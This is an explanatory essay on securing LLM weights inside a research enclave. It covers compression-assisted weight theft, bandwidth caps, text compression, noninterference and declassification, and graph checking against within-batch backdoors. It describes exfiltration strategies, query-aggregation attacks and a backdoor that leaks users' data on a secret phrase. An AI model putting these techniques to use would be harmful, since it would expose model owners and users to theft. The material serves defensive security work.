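Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers and compress them to a half or a quarter of that size to run the model more cheaply. Those compressed models have to work immediately, but a thief can compress the weights much further and then repair the damage with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could shrink weights 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss of quality.

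An experiment directly supports the lower figure, though only for a small model. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. They measured quality with MMLU, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
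| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The paper describes the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model lost much more quality but received a twentieth as much repair training, so comparing the two halves of the table is not a fair test of the effect of model size.

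The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. When Brown and colleagues compressed Llama 3 70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, the reconstructed numbers stayed close to the originals, but they did not run full evaluations of that model's abilities. In the Pythia family, larger models had smaller reconstruction errors at the same compression. If that pattern extends to models with a trillion weights, a very small copy might be enough for a thief, and a cautious operator would plan for that.

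These ratios are relative to 16-bit weights. A trillion of those take up 2 TB, so the compressed copies would be 125 GB and 20 GB. The next table gives the fewest runs that could carry each copy out. It also includes a request for the logits of one token, with a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Result of each run | Size | 1 TB copy | 125 GB copy | 20 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one 32-bit score | 4 bytes | 250 billion | 31 billion | 5 billion |
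| logits for one token, two bytes each | 64 kB | 16 million | 2 million | 310,000 |
| activations for a million tokens | 20 GB | 50 | 7 | 1 |

Scores remain safe under every assumption because, at 10,000 runs a day, leaking even the smallest copy would take more than 1,300 years. For logits, compression cuts the time from four years to one month. The activations returned by a single large request could hold the entire 20 GB copy.

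Developers can do little to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this increased the size of a compressed copy with a given accuracy by only 3% to 10%.

### From a proposal to a draft standard

RAND's list of acceptable interfaces already included arbitrary code on a machine with a tight limit on its output. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt examined whether a company could impose such a limit and still serve its customers, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. (Redwood Research is a non-profit group that works on AI safety.)

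Greenblatt compared the size of a model with all the text it would ever produce. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of training text per weight. If a company expected to generate vastly more text than that with its best model, it would usually do better to spend the money on training a better one. The model's lifetime output should therefore be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and compressing the text could reduce the gap further.

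Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Fabien Roger, who ran a small experiment for the post, compressed text to under 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

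Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. The argument applies to a company's best model, because cheaper models that serve huge numbers of requests produce much more text relative to their size.

By May 2025 Anthropic had begun to use bandwidth limits to protect model weights. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth of data leaving the systems that hold the weights. The company considered these controls more experimental than most of its other new measures, which followed established practice. An early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving those systems and why, which also helped them detect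 intrusions. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its other security would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It saw the controls as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection. Its security target at the time excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders, the main adversaries for a graph enclave.

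The draft SL5 standard extends SC-7(10), the control on preventing data theft in the security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if every attempt at detection fails. They also ask for bandwidth accounting, analysis of traffic patterns and monitoring for hidden data, but treat the physical limit as the hard cap behind these measures. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. An operator would also need to count research results that leave this way, or a large amount of data could bypass the cap.

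Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap relies on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Where they are not, the organisation needs other controls. Text and scores are small enough, but activations often are not, since a single result in the example above is 2% of the size of the uncompressed model and as large as its smallest copy. The standard suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its replies, or by combining and processing results inside the enclave. For interpretability research, the cap may be meaningful only with such reductions.

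### Enforcing the cap

The firmest cap is an outgoing connection whose hardware cannot exceed the limit. For 1 TB to take a year to leave, the connection can carry at most about 2.7 GB a day, or 254 kilobits per second. For 20 GB, the limit is about 55 MB a day, or 5 kilobits per second, which is about a tenth of the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. Incoming data needs no such limit, so researchers can still submit large graphs and datasets quickly.

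Redwood Research also recommends that several independent devices count the outgoing data. The operator could split the fibre-optic signal and send a copy to each device. If one device came from a different manufacturing process, a backdoor in the usual hardware would not affect it. Each device could be very simple, with a display for staff to read and no internet connection. The computers that run the cable would still need protection, because an attacker who controlled them might encode data in the timing of messages.

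A fixed rate is awkward for research, where a team may need a large result one day and nothing for the rest of the week. A common solution is a token bucket. (Tokens here are permits to send data, not fragments of words.) The bucket gains permits at a steady rate until it is full, and each byte that leaves uses one up. If the bucket holds permits for 1 GB and gains 100 MB a day, a team can take out 1 GB at once after a quiet period, but at most 1 GB + 30 × 100 MB = 4 GB over any 30 days. In general, with a bucket of size *b* and a rate *r*, at most *b* + *rt* can leave in time *t*.

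A token bucket usually runs in software, so it adds a little to the trusted code base, but its code is small enough to inspect thoroughly. A physically slower connection behind it, set to the highest burst the operator will accept, would limit the damage if the software failed.

Neither mechanism caps the total, so at 100 MB a day, 365 GB can leave in ten years. A cumulative budget does cap it. The operator counts every bit that each person and project has received, and refuses further requests when a budget runs out. Because the ceilings of separate runs add up, the recorded total is an upper limit on what a person can have learned since their first request. The bandwidth accounting in the SL5 draft could supply the figures, although Thiergart and colleagues do not describe individual budgets.

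The operator also has to decide when to reset a budget. A newly trained model with unrelated weights justifies a reset, but a fine-tuned version of the old model does not, because its weights may differ only slightly from those the thief has already partly copied.

A bit budget would give researchers a reason to ask for summaries instead of raw activations, since every bit they receive would count against it. Rounding the results would let them get more values from the same budget, but with less precision.

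### Compressing text to lower the cap

Operators cannot set a cap below the amount of data legitimate users need. If that data is text, operators can compress it before it crosses the boundary and lower the cap by the same factor. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how far text can be compressed. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

The lossless method puts the same small language model on both sides of the boundary. The model predicts each token of the text, and the encoder uses few bits for tokens that it predicted well. With ideal coding, a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. If the model rates all tokens in a vocabulary of about 100,000 as equally likely, the next token takes nearly 17 bits. The receiver runs the same model and uses its identical predictions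 to decode the exact text.

On real conversations between people and chatbots, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding small sets of extra weights, each trained on one topic, reduced it to 9%, or to 10% when software had to choose the set from the user's prompt alone.

Rinberg and colleagues compressed text further by not preserving its exact wording. They had Claude Opus rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible. The compressed rewrites were about 4% of the original size, or 3.4% when they chose the shortest of ten. Selecting the most compressible answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

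Their most extreme method replaces the reply with ten yes-or-no answers. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The much stronger Opus answers them inside the boundary, and Haiku revises its solution outside. The questions don't need to cross the boundary because Opus's side can run Haiku too, so only 10 bits leave, or 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full reply. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones after revising.

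Opus contributed less to these last results than it seems. On one test of school mathematics, Haiku recovered 19% of such problems when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. On competition mathematics, Haiku did better alone, recovering 11% compared with 7% with Opus's help. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering in these tests. Ten bits can sometimes carry a useful hint, but they come nowhere near replacing the model's full replies.

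In a companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg converts the gains from compression into the time needed to steal a model. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. Without compression, a thief who took over all the outgoing capacity could therefore steal the model in a day.

| Treatment of the text | Estimated time to steal 1 TB |
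|---|---|
| no compression | 1 day |
| lossless, with a small language model | 5 days |
| lossless, with extra weights for each topic | 10 days |
| brief rewriting, then compression | 20 days |
| ten yes-or-no answers, if they worked reliably | 250 days |

The starting figure is a rough estimate based on traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and the calculation contains an error. A trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB given in the post. Correcting this raises the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB a day and cuts every time in the table to a quarter of its value. A reader's comment under the post suggests 1 to 10 TB of text per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for a model's weights. It also cites a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic that refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". By all these estimates, a large text service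 sends out roughly one model's worth of data within days, so compression makes a real difference.

A graph enclave has far fewer users, so their text would fit under a much lower cap. Arrays of numbers are harder to handle, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test them. Language models are good at predicting language, so there is no reason to expect the same compression gains for activations. The lossless method also requires both sides to reproduce the small model's predictions exactly, which small differences in arithmetic between machines can prevent.

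### What a cap leaves exposed

A rate limit by itself only delays a thief, and the SL5 adversary can work for years, but the delay is useful if someone is monitoring for theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Rinberg's post distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can react from those that take days or weeks, which give staff time to investigate and cut the connection. If a theft takes long enough (the post suggests two years), newer models may have overtaken the stolen one.

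Brown and colleagues model the effect of delay for a public text service. Their largest values assume a thief who controls 200,000 customer accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the bits carrying stolen data. At that rate, removing an uncompressed model with 1.8 trillion weights would take 6,000 days. If the operator has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 0.25% chance of finishing. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%. They acknowledge that the constant chance of detection is a simplification, because a thief who moves more data may attract more attention. The calculation still shows that a cap and a detection system must be used together. If nobody can detect the theft, only a cumulative budget can stop it.

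An operator might try to make previously stolen fragments useless by regularly changing the weights in ways that leave the model's outputs the same. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo such changes in one layer and get it working again with little computation. Restoring a whole model that way appeared much harder. The method might slow down a patient thief, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

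The ceiling on leakage also applies to a thief who may be satisfied with less than the full model. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a general form of leakage in which the observer earns a score for a partly correct guess, and the same one-line argument shows that *n* bits of output multiply the expected score by at most 2*ⁿ*. Because such a thief needs fewer bits, the operator should base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing, not on the size of the stored file.

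That copy can be very small. Some companies specialise an existing model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights that takes up 10 to 200 MB, according to Rinberg's post. If the underlying model is public, the adapter is the only secret. A cap that lets a team send out 1 GB a day would also let a thief take a 100 MB adapter in 2.4 hours. Greenblatt considered whether a thief could instead use the data centre to train a smaller imitation of the model and remove that. This would occupy many GPUs for a long time, so limiting the computation allowed for each graph should make it difficult.

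Several people can get around individual budgets by pooling what they receive. Together, 200 researchers with budgets of 100 MB a year could extract the 20 GB copy within a year. An adversary who steals researchers' credentials could do the same without their cooperation. A laboratory with a few hundred vetted researchers is much less exposed to this than a public service with millions of accounts, but it still needs a limit on the total data leaving the enclave. The physical cap provides one because all the data has to use the same connection.

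Even a limit on total traffic leaves some room for theft, because operators have to set it above the average to allow for busy periods. A thief who uses only this spare capacity doesn't slow anyone's work, so no researcher complains and staff may take longer to notice.

No practical cap protects small secrets. The length of a model's hidden state, which attackers have recovered from public APIs, fits in two bytes. A password that the model memorised from its training data might take ten. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about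 every eight months because of better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing such knowledge among people and systems so that few have all of it. Graph authors already know the model's architecture, so the laboratory has to protect it by means other than a bandwidth limit.

### Choosing a limit

Thiergart and colleagues say that the cap should depend on the size of the model and the organisation's adversaries, but they leave the specific thresholds as an open question. An operator could divide the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights by how long it must stay safe. If the copy is 20 GB and the time is two years, about 27 MB a day can leave the enclave. Everyone at the laboratory shares this limit, which is enough for almost 7 million scores, the logits of about 430 tokens, or activations from about 1,400 tokens at 10,000 two-byte values per token. If the operator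 assumes that thieves can compress the weights only 16-fold, the daily limit rises to 171 MB, enough for activations from about 8,600 tokens.

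## Noninterference, and why no useful graph satisfies it

A limit on bits applies equally to all outputs of the same size, whatever they reveal. Noninterference is a much stricter standard, under which an output must reveal nothing about a secret. A graph violates it if its output gives a researcher any information about a trained model. The standard is still useful for an enclave because the operator can use its terms to state exactly what a permitted result may reveal.

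### Comparing runs with different weights

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference for computers with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the second group's outputs unchanged. For example, suppose a file does not exist at the start, and commands to create, write or delete it must not interfere with a certain user. The computer must then report to this user that the file doesn't exist, even after somebody has created it.

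For a computation graph, the same idea compares runs with different weights. Let *f* be the calculation, *W* the weights and *x* everything the researcher supplies. The graph satisfies noninterference if

*f*(*W*, *x*) = *f*(*W*′, *x*) for all weights *W* and *W*′ and every input *x*.

*W* and *W*′ have the same shapes because the researcher already knows the architecture. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the condition similarly, as a requirement that changing the confidential input must not change the public output. Each input then has only one possible output, whatever the weights are, so at most log₂ 1 = 0 bits can leak.

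The words "for all" make the condition hard to test. Take the matrix [[2, −1], [0, 3]] from the earlier example and a graph that multiplies it by (1, 0) and returns only the position of the larger result. The product is (2, 0), so the graph returns 1. With the weights [[1, 1], [0, 3]], the product is (1, 0), and the graph returns 1 again. With [[0, 1], [1, 0]], the product is (0, 1) and the graph returns 2, so the output does depend on the weights. One pair of runs with different outputs is enough to prove a violation, but testing can show that the condition holds only if it covers every pair.

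Security researchers call this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) explains that it concerns a set of runs rather than each run separately. An operator therefore can't establish noninterference by watching a graph run on the real weights, and has to analyse the graph itself.

When a graph uses random numbers, for instance to sample text from a model, noninterference requires that the probabilities of its outputs stay the same when the weights change. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss a program that sometimes prints a secret four-digit number and otherwise prints a random one. Every output is possible whatever the secret is, but anyone who runs the program often enough will see the secret number come up more often than the others.

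### Explicit and implicit flows

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) distinguishes two ways information can reach an output. An explicit flow occurs when a program copies a value or stores the result of a calculation that uses it. An implicit flow occurs when a value decides whether the program carries out some step. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* was not 0 before, its final value reveals whether *a* was 0. Even when the program skips the step, the unchanged *b* shows that *a* was not 0.

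Tensor graphs can contain both explicit and implicit flows. A graph that returns *W* or *Wx* has an explicit flow. An implicit flow can arise from a StableHLO operation that runs one of two smaller graphs, depending on a true-or-false value. If the weights determine that value and the two graphs return the constants 0 and 1, the output contains no number taken from the weights but still reveals one bit about them.

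Positions can leak information as well. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that writes a 1 into an array of zeros at the position given by the secret, then recovers the secret by searching for the 1. Similarly, when a language model chooses the most likely next token, the result is only a position in the vocabulary, but that position depends on the weights.

Denning tracks information flow by attaching a label to every value and stating which labels information may flow between. Protecting weights needs only two labels, public and secret, with flow allowed from public to secret but not back. When an operation combines several values, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. The join of public and secret is secret. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a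 join and a greatest label below both. Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, any consistent set of flow rules forms a lattice.

Labels can also be sets. Denning describes a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where information from medical and financial records may flow only to places cleared for both. An enclave that holds private test questions as well as weights could use the labels {weights}, {questions} and {weights, questions}. The model's accuracy on those questions would have the label {weights, questions}, so releasing it would need permission for both.

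Implicit flows need extra care in an ordinary program because the condition's label must be applied to every variable that either branch might change. This is easier in a pure graph, where the condition is an input to the operation that chooses between the smaller graphs, so the ordinary join rule covers it.

Labels tend to become more restrictive as a calculation proceeds, which Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep. In a neural network this happens almost immediately, because the first layer combines the public input with secret weights, and everything computed from its result carries the secret label. *GIF (2026)*, a paper on information flow in language models, notes that the classical rules don't specify how labels should pass through such a calculation and that cautious labelling marks too much. The join rule even applies the secret label to results that reveal nothing, such as *W* −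 *W*, which is zero for any finite weights and so satisfies noninterference.

### Four graphs

Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and submits four graphs.

| Graph | Result | Effect of changing the weights | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| average length of the questions | one number | none | satisfied |
| shapes of the model's activations | a list of sizes | none | satisfied |
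| accuracy on the questions | one number | the score can change | violated |
| logits for one token | 32,000 numbers | most of the numbers change | violated |

The average length doesn't depend on the weights. The shapes also satisfy noninterference, but only because the architecture fixes them. If a graph returned every activation above some threshold, the length of the list alone would violate noninterference, because it would depend on the weights.

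The accuracy score fails noninterference because it depends on the weights. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the score on four-choice questions would drop to about 25%. The score has only 1,001 possible values, so it reveals less than 10 bits, while the logits at two bytes each could reveal up to 512,000 bits. Both outputs fail noninterference, which doesn't measure how much an output reveals.

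No useful graph can satisfy noninterference, because the researcher could get any result that noninterference allows by using made-up weights outside the enclave. Strict noninterference would rule out interpretability research and even checking whether a week of training had improved the model.

Noninterference works better where secrets and outputs don't need to mix. Barthe lists machine-checked proofs for several real systems, including seL4, a small operating-system core that can isolate programs on the same machine from each other. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues applied noninterference to a language model's training data. They trained a separate component of the model on each restricted collection of documents and ran only the components that a user had clearance for, so changing a forbidden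 collection has no effect on that user's outputs. The design added at most 1.9% to the running time and gave users much better predictions than a model trained only on public data.

That solution depends on giving a useful answer without the forbidden data. A coding assistant can answer from the code an employee is allowed to read, but research on a model requires using the model. An enclave could still require noninterference between its users, so that one researcher's requests neither change nor reveal another's results.

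### Declassification and its four dimensions

Programs that cannot satisfy noninterference can use declassification, the deliberate release of secret information under a stated rule. Many ordinary programs need it. A login page reveals that a wrong guess is not the password, and a statistical office publishes the average of confidential salaries. *INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that lets untrusted analysts work interactively on confidential data. An analyst fine-tuning a model has to watch the training error to notice when the model starts memorising its examples. Strict noninterference often makes such systems unusable, so Bing and colleagues enforce a relaxed form, in which data may leave only if it satisfies a declassification policy.

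In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort such policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. We can illustrate all four with a typical request, in which a researcher wants to know a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions with one attention head switched off.

**What.** The rule can be an exception to noninterference. Let *s*(*W*) be the accuracy that the operator is willing to release, with the questions and the head already fixed. The graph complies if

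*s*(*W*) = *s*(*W*′) implies *f*(*W*, *x*) = *f*(*W*′, *x*).

Any two sets of weights with the same accuracy must then produce the same output, so the output can reveal the accuracy but nothing more about the weights. If *s* is constant, this condition is the same as noninterference. If *s*(*W*) = *W*, the condition allows any output, including the weights.

On the question of who controls a release, Sabelfeld and Sands describe a property called robust declassification, under which an attacker who can influence a program learns no more than one who only watches it. Whoever writes a graph can influence nearly everything about it. For the accuracy request, a colleague could choose the questions and write the scoring code, leaving the researcher to choose only the head. Strict robustness would still forbid that choice if it let the researcher learn more. A weaker version, qualified robustness,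 tolerates a limited amount of such influence.

An operator can restrict where secret information leaves the graph by requiring all of it to pass through one reviewed component. Information may flow from the weights to this component and from there to the researcher, but never directly from the weights to the researcher. This is intransitive noninterference, the variant proved for seL4. In the example, the component would be the scoring function, and no other part of the graph could supply an output. Goguen and Meseguer warned against trusting such components without restriction, and preferred a precise policy for each.

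**When** information may be released can depend on an event, such as a second person's approval or the publication of the weights. Sabelfeld and Sands also put in this category any rule that makes a secret slow to extract, which would include a limit on the rate of outgoing data. Permissions can also become stricter over time. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy (2026)* points out that noninterference assumes that what counts as secret never changes. It distinguishes between persistent and transient policies. After the rules tighten, a persistent policy lets a system reveal previously leaked information again, and a transient policy doesn't. An enclave would need one of these policies to handle a researcher who leaves a project but asks for another copy of an old result.

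A policy that covers only one dimension can be easy to defeat. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The rule restricts what the shop learns but not who picks the digits, so the shop can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases by asking for different digits each time. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore recommend combining the dimensions, and they formally combine "what" with "where".

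*Agent libOS (2026)*, a system for running AI agents, ties each release more closely to its circumstances. Each approval works once, for one actor, one destination, one exact piece of content and one version of its sources. An enclave could issue similar approvals for research results. *Agent libOS* does not claim noninterference, and its controls end once the recipient has the data.

### When the requester chooses what to average

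A program that is allowed to release only the average of some values can still reveal one of them, as Sabelfeld and Myers show in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. An average normally blurs the individual values. If two employees have salaries of 2 and 3, the average is 2.5 whichever of them earns more, so an observer can't tell who does. But an observer who writes the program can have it overwrite every salary with one employee's before it computes the average, which is then exactly that employee's salary.

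Interpretability researchers often average a model's activations over a dataset. If a rule permits any average over at least 1,000 texts, a researcher who chooses the texts can submit 1,000 copies of one sentence, and the average will be the exact activation for that sentence. A researcher who also controls the operations before the average can fill an array with copies of a single weight and average them to recover that weight.

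Sabelfeld and Myers propose a condition called delimited release to prevent such laundering. A program may reveal the average of its variables' initial values, but not the average of values it has since assigned to them. Their checker enforces this by rejecting any program that changes a variable and later declassifies an expression containing it. An enclave could follow the same principle by computing permitted averages directly from the stored weights, or from activations on a dataset that the laboratory has fixed.

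Delimited release does not prevent a requester from combining several permitted averages. Return to the matrix with the entries 2, −1, 0 and 3, and suppose that the operator permits averages of any three or more entries:

- The average of all four is 1, so their sum is 4.
- The average without the −1 is 5/3, so the sum of the other three is 5.

The difference, 4 − 5, is the missing entry. Both requests use the original values and comply with the rule. Delimited release lets the observer know every declared expression, but has no test for whether those expressions should be declared together. Goguen and Meseguer had already excluded this difficulty, which they called the aggregation problem, from their own method. It arises when people can use information they are authorised to have to infer information they are not.

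Yes-or-no answers add up in the same way. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. If it holds between 0 and 15 coins, four questions are enough to find the exact amount. For a wallet with 11 coins, the answers might be:

| At least | 8? | 12? | 10? | 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | yes | no | yes | yes |

Their checker rejects a program that runs the whole search, because the program changes the amount in the wallet between queries. It would accept four separate programs that each make one query about the original amount. In an enclave, each of these programs would be an ordinary request.

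The laboratory could prevent all these attacks by fixing the set to average, or the threshold to compare against, once for everyone. Repeating the request would then return the same number. But researchers could ask only the questions the laboratory had thought of in advance, and much of their work is finding new ones.

### Limiting the amount or the meaning

An operator can limit how much the outputs reveal ("no more than 100 bits") or what they reveal ("only the accuracy on these questions"). Sabelfeld and Sands treat limits on how much as an abstraction of limits on what. A limit on what is revealed specifies which secrets an observer may tell apart, while a limit on how much specifies only the number of groups the observer may sort the secrets into. Whether a number is even and whether it exceeds 1,000 are different facts, but each divides the possible numbers into two groups and so reveals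 at most one bit.

A limit on how much information a graph may output holds whatever the graph computes, but a rule about what the output may mean depends on evidence that the graph computes what it should. A hostile author can label any output "accuracy", so the operator has to supply the scoring function or prove that the submitted one is equivalent.

Rules about meaning can also leave out how long an attack takes. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a policy that lets an observer compare a secret with a guess. With enough guesses the observer can learn the whole secret, so a definition based only on what the observer could eventually learn treats this policy the same as releasing the secret outright. But guessing a long random secret takes vastly longer than reading it. Counting the bits revealed accounts for this difference, because each answer reveals at most one bit.

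The bit count doesn't distinguish a safe result from a harmful one of the same size. Sixteen bits can hold a model's accuracy to a hundredth of a percent, the exact value of one weight, or two characters of a password that the model memorised in training. One bit can reveal that a particular patient's record was in the training data. The logits for an innocuous sentence take up 64 kB, and a researcher may have a good reason to see all of them. A budget large enough for those logits would also allow about half a million one-bit disclosures like the one about the patient.

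An operator who knows what an output means can also deduct less from a bit budget. If a graph returns a million zeros when one weight is negative and a million ones otherwise, an operator who knows this can count the output as one bit, while one who looks only at its size has to count the whole file.

A limit on the amount of information leaked therefore suits the weights of a large model. But protecting a patient's record or a memorised password requires a rule about what the information means, and whoever writes that rule has to understand what the output would reveal.

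## Checking a graph before it runs

To enforce a rule about what an output may mean, an operator needs evidence that the graph computes what its author says it does. Analysing the graph before it runs can provide some of this evidence. Automated tools can already prove that one user's data never reaches another user's output. They cannot prove the same for the weights, because every useful output depends on them, but a check can still restrict how the weights reach the outputs.

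### Why a graph is easier to analyse than a program

Static analysis examines a program without running it, to find out what could happen in any run. This is difficult for ordinary software. A Python program, for example, can choose which function to call based on its input, repeat a loop an unpredictable number of times, or write new code and execute it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) notes that, because of such complications, analysis of compiled programs can usually only detect possible leaks. A model's graph is constrained enough to allow a proof that there are no leaks.

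In a graph without loops, each operation runs at most once, so a checker can analyze the graph in a single pass from inputs to outputs. Many graph languages include a loop operation, but an operator can reject any loop without a fixed number of repetitions, and the checker can write out the remaining loops in full. Because array shapes are fixed, the checker can determine how many numbers each array will hold and keep a separate record for each number. The language also has a known list of operations, so the checker's developers can write one rule for each operation and apply it to any graph.

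### The Batch Isolation Checker

Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker to counter an attack on services that process several users' requests at once. Such a service stacks the requests into one array, called a batch, runs the model on it and splits up the results, which uses the hardware more efficiently. Each user's output should depend only on that user's input, but an attacker who can alter the model's graph can add operations that copy one user's output into another user's reply when a secret phrase appears. Ordinary tests would not include the phrase, and a human reviewer would probably miss the change, since two versions of the attack together added only 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000.

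The checker tries to prove noninterference between the users in a batch, in three stages:

1. **Labelling.** Every array in the graph gets a shadow tensor, a second array of the same shape that holds labels instead of values. The labels of the model's input record which user supplied each number. Weights get a neutral label.
2. **Propagation.** For each operation, a rule works out the labels of the result from the labels of the inputs.
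3. **Comparison.** The checker compares the label of every output number with the user who should receive it. One number with another user's label is enough to flag the graph.

A complete record of influences would be large. With 64 users in a batch, each number in the graph would need 64 yes-or-no marks. But the checker only has to know whether a value depends on no user, one user or several, so it stores just the lowest and highest user numbers that may have influenced the value. If the two are equal, the value depends on a single user. To combine two labels, the checker takes the lower minimum and the higher maximum:

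(*a*, *b*) ⋆ (*c*, *d*) = (min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*)).

For example, combining a value from user 3 with one from user 7 gives the label (3, 7). This label doesn't show whether user 5 also contributed, but that doesn't matter because the value is already mixed. The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. A mixed label stays mixed because combining labels can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum.

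The propagation rules are much simpler than the operations themselves:

| Kind of operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| element-wise, one input | sine, replacing negative numbers with zero | keep each label |
| element-wise, two inputs | addition | combine the two labels at each position |
| reducing | matrix product, maximum | combine the labels of all the numbers that feed each result |
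| data-moving | reshape | move the labels in the same way as the values |

Data-moving operations that pick or overwrite numbers at positions listed in another array need their own rules. If the positions are constants, the checker can work out exactly which labels move. If the positions are random, a flag in their labels makes the checker allow for every possible value.

### Two users and three operations

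Suppose two users each submit a row of two numbers, and let *W* again be [[2, −1], [0, 3]]. A graph multiplies each row by *W*, finds the largest result and divides by it. A safe version finds the largest result in each row separately, while a faulty version finds the largest in the whole array.

If user 1 submits (2, 1) and user 2 submits (1, 2), the matrix product gives (4, 1) and (2, 5). The final outputs and their labels are:

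| Version | User 1's output | Label | User 2's output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest in each row | (1, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.4, 1) | (2, 2) |
| largest in the whole array | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 2) | (0.4, 1) | (1, 2) |

In the faulty version, the largest number is 5 and comes from user 2. If user 1 knows that their own largest result was 4, they can divide 4 by 0.8 to recover the 5.

The checker finds this fault without knowing any values. The matrix product combines each user's label with the neutral label of *W*, so the rows still carry (1, 1) and (2, 2). Finding the largest number in the whole array combines these into (1, 2), and the division then spreads the mixed label to every output. User 2's output is the same in both versions, but the checker flags it too, because with other inputs the largest number could come from user 1.

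As with *W* − *W* earlier, the rules can also flag a graph that doesn't leak, such as one that adds another user's value to a result and then subtracts it again. A graph that passes, however, is proved safe under the checker's assumptions.

### Results on public models

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on 1,680 model files from the ONNX Community on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. ONNX is a common format for storing models as graphs. The checker proved 361 of the files free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269.

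The leakage was unintended and came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, an operation that converts numbers to 8-bit integers while the model runs. To choose the scale, the operation finds the smallest and largest values in the whole array, including other users' values, much as the faulty graph above does. Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit.

Each file took less than 30 minutes to check on a server with 32 virtual processors. This is a short wait for a public service, which has to check a model only once before deploying it. Half an hour would be much more inconvenient for a researcher who submits a new graph every few minutes, although most such graphs would be far smaller than the largest models in the test.

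The other 1,050 files received neither result. Before the checker could analyse a file, the team had to confirm that it was valid, fix the size of every array, find out whether and how the model used batches, and make sure the checker had a rule for every operation. The 361 proofs apply only to the input sizes the team tested. An operator would have to repeat the check for every size in use, because a graph could contain a hidden change that takes effect only at a particular size.

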